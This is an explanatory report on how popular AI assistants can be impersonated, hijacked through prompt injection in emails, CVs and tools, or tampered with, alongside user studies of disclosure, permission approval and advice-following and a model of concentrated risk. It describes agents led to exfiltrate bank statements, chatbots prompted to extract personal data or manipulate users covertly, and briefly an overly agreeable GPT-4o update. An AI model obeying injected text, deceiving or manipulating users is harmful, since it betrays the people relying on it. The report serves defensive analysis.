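# Widely trusted AI assistants as targets for hijacking and impersonation

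## What stands between a user and an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The assistant answers a user's requests and increasingly acts on them by searching the web, drafting email, editing files and placing orders. More than a billion people use a handful of these products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An assistant's provider is the company that trains or runs it and publishes its official apps.

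Hardly anyone runs a leading model at home. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that few organisations have the hardware, data and engineering this requires, so the provider keeps the model on its own servers and users reach it over the internet. A chain of software, companies and text written by strangers connects the user to the model, and the user sees only the nearest part of it.

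### One request, from the device to the answer

Before a user can ask an AI assistant to "summarise my mail and pay the invoice", they have to find the assistant through a search engine or an app store, install an app or a browser extension, and log in. At login, the provider's server gives the app a token, a long secret string that the app sends with every later request in place of the password. The server treats any request with a valid token as coming from the user, even if someone else has obtained the token.

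The request goes to the provider's server, where ordinary software assembles the text that the model will read. The text starts with the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model. The user's words follow, often with notes that the assistant has stored from earlier conversations. The model computes its reply using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any text.

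To get the mail it has to summarise, the model outputs a request to use a tool, in this case a connection to the mailbox. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the messages to the text. The user must have granted this access beforehand, and it is broader than the task requires. For Gmail, ChatGPT requests a permission that covers reading, composing and sending, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). The permission excludes only immediate permanent deletion. A user who wanted only a summary has therefore also allowed ChatGPT to send mail in their name.

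A setting restrains that power day to day. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", the last with a warning of elevated risk. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the setting determines only when ChatGPT asks before using the access it already has, so none of the options removes that access.

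To pay an invoice, the model finds a message with an amount and an account number and calls a payment tool. For the financial transactions that some ChatGPT plug-ins support, such as asset trades, OpenAI requires a separate confirmation each time, on a screen that the financial company controls. It is good to have the last check outside the assistant, but the user still has to notice that the invoice is fraudulent.

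Each link in this chain has its own keeper and its own way to fail:

| Link | Who controls it | What the user takes on trust | What an attacker who held it could see or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result or app store | The search engine or store, and whoever advertises there | That the listing leads to the real provider | Send the user to a counterfeit site or app |
| Device and operating system | The system's maker and any administrator | That the screen shows what the software really did | Read files and memory, install a hostile update, forge what appears on screen |
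| App or browser extension | Its publisher, normally the provider | That the program is the provider's and nobody has altered it | Copy or change requests and answers, act through the open login |
| Login | The user and the provider, sometimes a separate sign-in company | That nobody else has the password or token | Read past conversations, give the assistant orders as the user |
| Provider's servers | The provider, its staff and its hosting companies | That the provider runs the model it advertises and guards the data | Read requests and answers, substitute another model |
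| System prompt | The provider, or a developer building on its model | That instructions the user never sees do not work against them | Steer the answers of everyone whose assistant uses that prompt |
| Model weights | The provider, with suppliers of data and software behind it | That training left nothing hidden in the model | Plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger |
| Tools and add-ons | The provider or third parties | That the tool does what its description promises | Keep the data it receives, return false results or new instructions |
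| Outside content | Anyone who can write a web page or an email | That text to be summarised stays mere text | Slip in instructions that the model may follow |
| Stored memory | The provider keeps it; conversations and connected accounts feed it | That the notes are true and harmless | Influence later conversations on other subjects |

If an attacker controls the device, the other links hardly matter. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) treats a fully malicious maker of the operating system as a general compromise of the machine. This seems right, because such an attacker can read the user's mail without any help from an assistant. An approval box on the screen is also only as trustworthy as the software that draws it.

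Users cannot inspect the provider's servers. They send data, receive an answer, and have to take the provider's word for which model produced it. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for models delivered as a service. Some were cryptographic and hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider, but a customer could not adopt any of these alone. Outsiders can also sometimes learn information without controlling any link between the user and the assistant. The same survey cites attacks that infer other customers' requests from timing on shared servers, and attacks that read encrypted answers from the lengths of the data packets.

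No one effectively controls the outside content that reaches an assistant. Mailboxes accept messages from strangers, and OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. A stranger can therefore choose when such a task starts and what text the assistant reads, perhaps while the user is asleep, although the task pauses if an action needs approval. Some of the incoming information may also be retained. With memory switched on, information from a connected Google account can help personalise later conversations, and OpenAI tells users that disconnecting the account does not delete the saved memories.

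### Impersonation, hijacking and tampered releases

Impersonation means presenting something else as the genuine assistant. It attacks the links at the user's end: the search result, the store listing, the login page. The victim may never reach the provider at all. Or the fake may pass each request on to a real model and copy everything on the way, in which case the answers will be perfectly good and will prove nothing about the app. (Security agencies also use the word in another sense. For the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, "agent impersonation" includes the case where someone steals an agent's secret keys and poses as that agent to other software.)

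Hijacking means making a genuine assistant serve an attacker instead of its user. The app and server are authentic, but the attack enters through outside content, a tool's output or stored memory. It usually works by prompt injection, which is text crafted to override the instructions the model should follow. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the assistant, and indirect when the attacker hides it in a web page, document or email that the assistant will read for someone else. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American standards institute NIST, uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. An attacker with a stolen login can get much the same result without prompt injection.

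A tampered release is a version of the assistant's software that an attacker has altered and that reaches users through a channel they trust, such as the official update. Because the app itself is compromised, a user can be harmed without making any mistake. Devices check a cryptographic signature before running many programs, but this helps little if the attacker altered the software before the provider signed it. Tampered releases are a kind of supply-chain attack, which reaches users by compromising the software, tools or suppliers that a product depends on. Supply-chain attacks also include corrupted add-ons (third-party plug-ins, skills or connectors that give an assistant new instructions or tools) and poisoned training data.

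The remaining risk is on the provider's side, where an intruder or employee can change the assistant by rewriting its system prompt or swapping its weights. Every installed app would still be genuine and correctly signed.

Sorting attacks by link is useful because a defence at one link usually does little against attacks on another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states formally that a control that reads only its own layer's data does not improve the odds of catching an attack whose payload is entirely in another layer. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the layers' data never overlap, which real products often violate, but the proposition holds well enough as a working rule. For example, a valid signature on the app does not show whether the emails it reads are safe, and a model that resists hidden instructions does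 not protect someone typing into a counterfeit assistant.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

Programs have mistakenly run data as instructions for decades. In an attack called SQL injection, text that someone enters in a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command.

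A language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of the mailbox as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it predicts the next token from all of them together. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him. The recruiter means the line to be assessed as part of the CV, but the model may follow it because it reads like an instruction.

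Providers label each stretch of text by source and train models to rank the labels. The ranking in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) runs from system to developer to user to tool, so an email fetched by a tool should have the least authority. But models only learn to follow this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a piece of text. They used identical passages under different labels so that only the label could matter. When they then tried text whose style and label disagreed, text that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even when its label marked it as the output of a tool.

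Training can still make models more likely to resist prompt injection, and OpenAI reports that it did in its own tests. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as cleanly as SQL injection was, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

### A chatbot that talks and an agent that holds permissions

How much harm a fooled model can do depends on what it is connected to. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a user asks an assistant for help finding an apartment, and hidden text in a listing gets it to recommend the wrong one. In the other, a user asks an agent to deal with the night's email, and one of the messages gets it to find bank statements in the mailbox and send them to the attacker. The trick is the same in both, but the first user can still visit the apartment and turn it down, while the second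 user's statements are gone before the user has read any of the email.

An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition. Memory also makes an agent harder to filter. A model that keeps nothing between requests takes one input and gives one output, so a filter at each end can at least inspect everything. An agent with memory may, as Chu describes, take in a planted note in one session and act on it weeks later in another, so neither session alone contains the whole attack.

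Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone without privileges manipulates into acting for them. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent took these actions under its own identity.

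The Frontier Model Forum passes on a rule of thumb that it is dangerous to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A household request such as "Summarise my mail and pay the invoice" involves all three, and it is hard to see how an assistant could handle correspondence and bills without them. The agencies, writing for governments and companies, advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but managing a private mailbox would hardly qualify either.

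### What heavy use could change

Heavy use of an assistant can mean that one person gives it more and more access, or that very many people use it. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* argues that each app a user opens to the assistant makes it more valuable to an attacker and adds another way in. When an assistant has many users, they have separate devices and mailboxes but may all depend on the same update channel, system prompt and weights, so an attacker who compromises one of these shared parts could affect every user. A booby-trapped email has to reach each mailbox separately, though the attacker need write it only once if the same wording works on everyone's assistant.

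Popularity can also improve security. A large provider can pay for security staff that a small one cannot, and when it blocks a new attack on its servers, it protects all its users. The overall effect of size is therefore unclear. Heavy use of one assistant could make impersonation, hijacking and tampering more likely, and it could also make them more damaging when they succeed, so the two effects need to be measured separately. Large numbers of fake apps using a famous assistant's name, for example, would be evidence that attackers target popular assistants, but would not show how much each victim loses.

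## What users give an assistant and how far they follow it

When an attacker hijacks or imitates an assistant, a user's losses depend on what they have told it, what they have let it do, and how readily they act on its advice. Either kind of attack can deliver bad advice immediately. A counterfeit app starts with no history or access, so its makers have to get the victim to supply them. A hijacked assistant may already have permission to send email, which its user granted months ago and has since forgotten.

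### Information disclosed

People volunteer a good deal of personal information to chatbots that were not set up to extract it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites one analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which users revealed private medical records and payslips, and another of chatbot logs in which they discussed their health and relationships.

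The team, based mainly at King's College London, built twelve chatbots to test how much personal information a chatbot could get by trying, and randomly assigned 502 people to one each. The chatbots combined three openly available models with four system prompts, one of which was ordinary. Under a "direct" prompt the chatbot asked for personal details at every turn, and under a "user-benefits" prompt it answered the person's question first and then asked. A "reciprocal" prompt added sympathy, assurances of confidentiality and short stories about other people's experiences. The models refused plain instructions to collect personal details but complied when told to play an investigator or detective. Participants thought they were giving feedback on a chatbot and could talk about anything they liked. Afterwards a program counted the personal details in each conversation.

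Most conversations with the ordinary chatbots contained hardly any personal information. Among the malicious versions, the direct and user-benefits ones collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal version collected less, but still far more than the ordinary chatbots. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports an increase of up to 12.5 times. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious version disclosed something, compared with 24% of those given a web form that offered a more personal chat in return. Much of what people disclosed was mild. They mentioned age, hobbies and country most often, and health conditions and income less often.

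The raw counts overstate how much the pushier chatbots learned, because people lied to them. One participant gave the name "Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". The researchers compared some of the answers with participants' records at the recruitment company and confirmed 40 cases of false details. Of these, 33 came from conversations with the direct or user-benefits versions and only four from the reciprocal one. Participants also trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and none complained that it made them uncomfortable. A competent attacker would surely use the sympathetic approach and accept fewer details so that more of them were true.

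All of this happened in one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot on an unbranded web page. An intruder who gets into a regular user's account can read the stored conversations without asking anything, so the King's College trial probably understates how much a long-standing account is worth to an attacker. It is less clear how much a famous name would help a fake assistant. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans recruited for an experiment on manipulation reported relatively low comfort with sharing personal information with AI, although more than half used it daily or almost daily. But participants in the King's College trial often kept disclosing details even when they thought a chatbot was asking too much, so people's stated caution is a poor guide to what they will disclose.

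### Permissions granted

We found no count of how many people connect a mailbox, a calendar or a bank account to an assistant. The good data come from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests.

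That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But it looks worse given that users reject Claude's proposals 39% of the time when it presents a whole plan. They evidently push back when asked something they can judge.

Anthropic also tested this directly. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after fifty or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it published them to justify replacing the requests with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment and may have cared less than they would on their own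 projects. These limitations less easily explain the decline over a session, though the testers who reached fifty requests may have been hastier to begin with.

An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue. Many users respond by turning the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

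Reading an agent's requests carefully would not always protect users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information for anyone to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the user would have to open the file to see.

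*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it is not necessarily a sign of trust. Experienced people may also supervise differently without supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This is a sensible way to catch an agent drifting from its task, but it is much less effective against an attack that needs one command and a few seconds.

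The decision to approve an agent's actions is moving from the user to automatic review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews five commercial agents and finds that the only alternative to asking the user is often an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, including for work other than coding. By Anthropic's own figures, this is an improvement for the typical user, but the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

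It is unclear whether programmers' habits carry over to private mail and money. People might read a household assistant's requests more carefully, because there would be fewer of them and a request to pay someone £400 is much easier to understand than a shell command. But as the account of ChatGPT's Gmail connection above showed, a person may grant permission to read and send mail together on the first day and never think about it again.

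### Advice followed

An attacker who controls an assistant's answers needs no permissions if the user will carry out the harmful step. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested how often people follow an assistant that is wrong. They used reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an intuitive but incorrect answer. Participants could choose to consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave them a right or a wrong answer. An attacker could do something similar by rewriting a system prompt.

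*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* covers three experiments with 1,372 people. In the first, with 359 people, those who consulted the assistant followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Compared with people who had no assistant, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, the contrast between accurate and faulty assistance is reported in the abstract as a Cohen's h of 0.81, a measure of the gap between two proportions for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

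Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting AI's answers uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. "Surrender" may be too strong a word. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and instant feedback on their answers, and PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate at which people rejected wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. Since such small incentives roughly doubled the rate, some of the surrender was surely just a reasonable unwillingness to work hard on a puzzle that didn't matter. Even with the incentives, though, people still accepted most of the wrong advice.

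People keep more of their own judgment when they have already made a decision. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own, which 81% did. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the advice, on average by about half the suggested distance. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

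Moving only halfway towards an assistant's advice is a decent defence when the choice is a matter of degree, but it doesn't help when the advice is to install a program or send a payment, because those actions can't be done partway.

Other findings also suggest that users don't follow assistants blindly. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite one study in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, and another in which few adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that offered patients a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Only 17% used it, but the patients with access said they were less likely to comply with medical advice. An assistant can therefore weaken another adviser's standing even if few people consult it.

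These experiments mostly measure what people do with an answer, but an attacker could also have the assistant argue for one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the share expected by chance. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. Most of the increase therefore came from the persuasion, not the chat format. The result held across five leading models from different companies.

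Attackers lose some influence by being subtle. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, far fewer than with the openly persuasive version but still far more than with search. Only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias. The stakes were low, since steered readers still got a free book, and most of those who had preferred the book to a dollar kept it after learning they had been steered.

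How far people follow an assistant on more important decisions seems to depend on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that a chatbot explicitly instructed to manipulate people made the odds that they would strengthen a belief about finance 4.76 times as high as in a control group. The figure was only 1.46 for public policy and 1.04 for health, the latter indistinguishable from no effect. For financial decisions involving money, it was 1.52, which suggests that changing people's stated beliefs is much easier than getting them to spend money.

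### Whether trust makes an attack worse

Shaw and Nave found that participants with higher trust in AI followed it more uncritically, which suggests that people who trust an assistant will be harmed more if it is turned against them. But trust in AI in general is different from trust in a particular product, and most of these experiments used assistants that were new to the participants. Choi and colleagues told people only that an AI system had produced the portfolio. Futurism reports that Shaw and Nave's participants used ChatGPT, which is a familiar name, but none of these experiments appears to have changed the name while keeping the answers the same, as a study would need to do to measure how much a brand affects how far people follow an assistant.

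Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for some participants, a survey-based profile for others, and no personal information for the rest. People's sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. Years of use could plausibly change these perceptions more than five days did, but the experiment did not include an attack.

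*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a hijacked assistant. The researchers built a platform with nine AI agents, compromised all of them, and gave each of 303 people three tasks. In one task, hidden text in a CV influenced how a recruitment assistant ranked candidates. In another, a malicious email made a mail assistant send out private information and delete the evidence. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among people shown only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, even counting those who answered "unsure", and just 2.7% correctly described the attack. Some attacks leave nothing odd in the final answer, so part of this failure is due to the design of the attack rather than to the user.

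People who doubted the AI's correctness during a task noticed an attack 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it. Noticing could have caused the doubt, though, since anyone who spots something strange will trust the answer less. Trust measured beforehand is better evidence, but the results are mixed. Participants who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust, averaging 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.96. But when Li and colleagues divided people into high and low initial trust, the two groups noticed at almost the same rate, 8.3% and 8.2%.

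Self-reported checking habits did not help much either. About three quarters said they often checked AI output, yet those who claimed to check most were no better at noticing. One participant checked only the first few results and trusted the rest once those matched. Technical professionals noticed 6.8% of the time and others 9.6%, which Li and colleagues treat as a paradox of expertise. In groups of this size the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that expertise protected anyone.

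No known study has hijacked an assistant and then observed its regular users. Regular users might notice a change sooner because they know how the assistant normally behaves, or later because they have stopped checking it. Users noticed when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, but nobody had designed that change to escape attention. The claim that trust worsens an attack is plausible and has some correlational support, but the evidence that people miss attacks is much stronger than the evidence that trust is the reason.

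### What warnings can do

Warnings have produced very different results:

| Experiment | Warning | Outcome measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Notice in advance and "Sponsored" labels | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| Smith and colleagues | Tags and explanations on manipulative replies | Belief shift towards the chatbot's goal, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
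| Li and colleagues | Alert that interrupts the task | Noticed something unusual | 8.6%, with a one-time disclaimer | 25.0% |

The drop in the book experiment was too small to be statistically significant. A sponsorship label gives readers no reason to think a book is bad, so ignoring it may have been sensible. Smith and colleagues gave much more information to participants, who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appeared, and from then on participants could see which phrases were manipulative, what the tactic was and whose interest it might serve. Even so, their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions fell more than their intention to act on its advice.

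However, Smith and colleagues took the warnings from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which an attacker will not provide. When they tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which measures belief change in 1,035 conversations, gives more reason for optimism about detection. But it also finds that the manipulative strategies models learn to detect do not correlate with how far people's beliefs move, so a detector could work as intended and still warn people about the wrong conversations.

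Interrupting people seems to work better than showing a disclaimer, but Li and colleagues give inconsistent group sizes (about 100 people per warning in one place, and 183, 60 and 60 in another), so the exact percentages may be unreliable. However, people who saw the more active warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the system more afterward, apparently because they took the alerts as proof that someone was looking after them.

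The benefit depended heavily on how easily people could check what the assistant had done. With the interrupting alert, the share of users who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, which they could reread. It rose only from 9.3% to 15% for the mail assistant, where users would have had to look for a message the assistant had already deleted.

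## Whether reliance on one assistant concentrates risk

If an assistant leaks a person's bank statements, that person suffers the same loss however many other people use it. How much popularity adds to the overall danger depends on how concentrated assistant use is. Published estimates of ChatGPT's share range from under half to more than four fifths.

### How concentrated use is

Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, told the newsletter Big Technology in November 2026 that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The number of people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that someone with several accounts, devices or cookies can be counted more than once, as OpenAI's own research acknowledges.

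The marketing firm Graphite gives the highest estimate of ChatGPT's share, more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) notes that this figure measures sessions, not people. Somebody who opens ChatGPT ten times a day adds ten times as much to the total as somebody who opens it once.

Sensor Tower (2026), an analytics company, counts unique users across apps and websites. By that measure, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was 46.4% by the end of May, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts only website visits, so it leaves out mobile apps and assistants without their own site, such as Meta AI. It also understates the share of Gemini,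 which many people use through Android or Google's office software.

| Source | Period | What it counts | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Weekly users, with possible duplicates | 1.2 billion |
| Graphite | September 2026 | Web and app sessions, six chatbots | More than 81% |
| Momentic | October 2026 | Website visits, seven chatbots | 56.6% |
| Sensor Tower | May 2026 | Unique users, app and web | 46.4% |

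The right measure of reliance depends on the attack. A tampered update endangers everyone who has the app, including people who rarely open it, so the number of users is the best measure. A malicious web page can do harm only while an assistant is reading it, so the number of sessions is a closer measure.

The number of people exposed can grow even as an assistant's market share falls. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). It has since gained roughly 300 million, in a year when its share dropped below half on Sensor Tower's measure. An attacker who took over a component used by all ChatGPT users would reach more people now than when the product dominated the market.

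Market shares of consumer apps also understate the concentration, because many other companies build their products on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together at 80% of the market for such models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, estimates the share of the top three suppliers to businesses at 88% in late 2025. Someone who leaves a famous assistant for a small company's app may therefore still be talking to the same model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British finance, argues that individual firms cannot see this kind of shared dependency or fix it with their own controls.

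### A simple model of shared loss

Suppose N people divide equally among k AI assistants. Each year an attacker compromises each assistant with probability q, and every user of a compromised assistant loses an amount L. The expected annual loss is NqL, whatever k is. With four assistants instead of one, an attacker is about four times as likely to compromise at least one, but each compromise reaches only a quarter as many people.

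The number of assistants does affect how widely losses vary from year to year:

Variance = N²L² × q(1 − q) × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Here r is the correlation between compromises of any two assistants. It is 0 if the compromises are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The formula comes from adding up k possible losses of NL/k each. Each compromise is a yes-or-no event with probability q, so its variance is q(1 − q), and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of assistants adds r times that amount.

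With a billion users and an invented q of 1%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Expected victims a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 10 million | 99.5 million |
| Four assistants, r = 0 | 10 million | 50 million |
| Four assistants, r = 0.5 | 10 million | 79 million |

With four independent assistants instead of one, the chance of at least one compromise in a year rises from 1% to 3.9%, but a typical compromise has 250 million victims instead of a billion. The average number of victims per year is the same, but the public would probably feel less safe because there would be four times as many scandals.

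Correlation between compromises removes much of the benefit of relying on several assistants. With a correlation of 0.5, once one assistant has been compromised, any other has about a 50% chance of being compromised in the same year. Adding more assistants then helps very little. Even with an unlimited number, the standard deviation would stay above 70 million.

Real markets don't split evenly. For independent assistants, the sum of the squared market shares takes the place of 1/k in the formula. Sensor Tower's shares make the market equivalent to a little over three equal assistants, with a standard deviation of about 55 million victims. Graphite's make it equivalent to about one and a half, with a standard deviation of about 81 million. So the choice between counting people and counting sessions changes the answer about as much as the choice between one assistant and two. (Both calculations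 assume that each person uses only one assistant, which is false for many people.)

### When concentration raises expected harm

In this model, a risk-neutral society would be indifferent to concentration. Concentration raises expected harm only if harm does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, or if q differs between large and small assistants.

Suppose first that harm grows faster than the number of victims, say as that number to the power 1.5. Four independent assistants then produce about half the expected harm of one. Harm could grow this way if victims compete for help. A bank can reverse a few thousand fraudulent payments in a day, but if hijacked assistants sent a hundred million, its staff couldn't reverse them before the money was gone.

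The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best-known recent example of a shared software failure, although no attacker caused it. CrowdStrike, which sells security software to companies, sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, fewer than 1% of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often had to be repaired by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion.

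An airline can work around one failed computer but has to stop flying if it loses thousands at once, which suggests that harm grows faster than the number of machines that fail. We can't tell from the CrowdStrike outage how much of the damage came from the number of machines and how much from who owned them, because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and hospitals. For assistants, who is affected may matter more than how many. A compromise that reached a million hospital and bank employees could easily do more damage than one that reached fifty million people asking for recipes.

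Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of victims. A thief who steals a billion mailboxes but has to read them by hand will exploit only a few. If harm grew as the square root of the number of victims, dividing users equally among four independent assistants, each as likely to be breached as the single one, would double the expected harm, because each theft would do half as much harm but four times as many would be expected. The need to read by hand used to protect most victims of large data thefts, but it protects them less now that a criminal can have a language model do the reading.

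### When an attack is worth its cost

The other assumption, that q doesn't depend on size, is harder to defend, because attackers choose their targets. For an attacker who wants money, an attack pays when

success probability × users reached × value per user > cost.

An attack with a 1% chance of success that would earn one cent per user is worth $120,000 on average against an assistant with 1.2 billion users, and $1,200 against one with 12 million. If the attack costs $50,000, only the larger assistant is worth attacking, but if the cost falls to $1,000, both are. Small assistants therefore have some protection because they are unprofitable to attack, and they lose it as attacks get cheaper. The large assistant also faces more danger as costs fall, because attacks with much poorer odds become worth trying.

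The inequality describes criminals better than spies. A government that wants one minister's conversations will attack whatever assistant the minister uses, almost regardless of the assistant's market share.

Security researchers had a similar argument about Apple's Macintosh, which for years attracted very little malicious software. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change. As MacSurfer sets out the model, he assumed that Windows users ran antivirus software that caught 80% of new malware and that Mac users ran none. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs and v is the value of infecting one, criminals become indifferent between the two when

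(1 − 0.8)fv = (1 − f)v.

This gives f = 0.83, so Macs become worth attacking when they reach about a sixth of the market.

Mass attacks on Macs came earlier than O'Donnell's model predicted. Macs had only 11% of the market by the time of the Flashback trojan in 2012, according to *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, a post by Sparrowvsrevolution on the technology forum Slashdot. O'Donnell suggested that he might have underestimated Windows antivirus software. In his equation, a threshold of 11% implies that antivirus caught about 88% of new malware, which isn't far from his guess. But this is a modest success at best, because that catch rate is only loosely known and adjusting it can make the model fit almost any date. The model also leaves out the extra work of switching to Macs. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that attackers could readily buy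 tools for Windows but had to build their own for Macs.

O'Donnell's equation is still useful for assistants because it shows how much better defended the most popular one must be for attackers to prefer a rival. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT has about 4.5 times as many users as Claude. If a victim is worth the same on either, an attacker who can choose only one will prefer ChatGPT unless an attempt on it is less than about 22% as likely to succeed as an attempt on Claude. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the difference in their defences is anywhere near that large. Attackers also don't have to choose if the same trick works on both.

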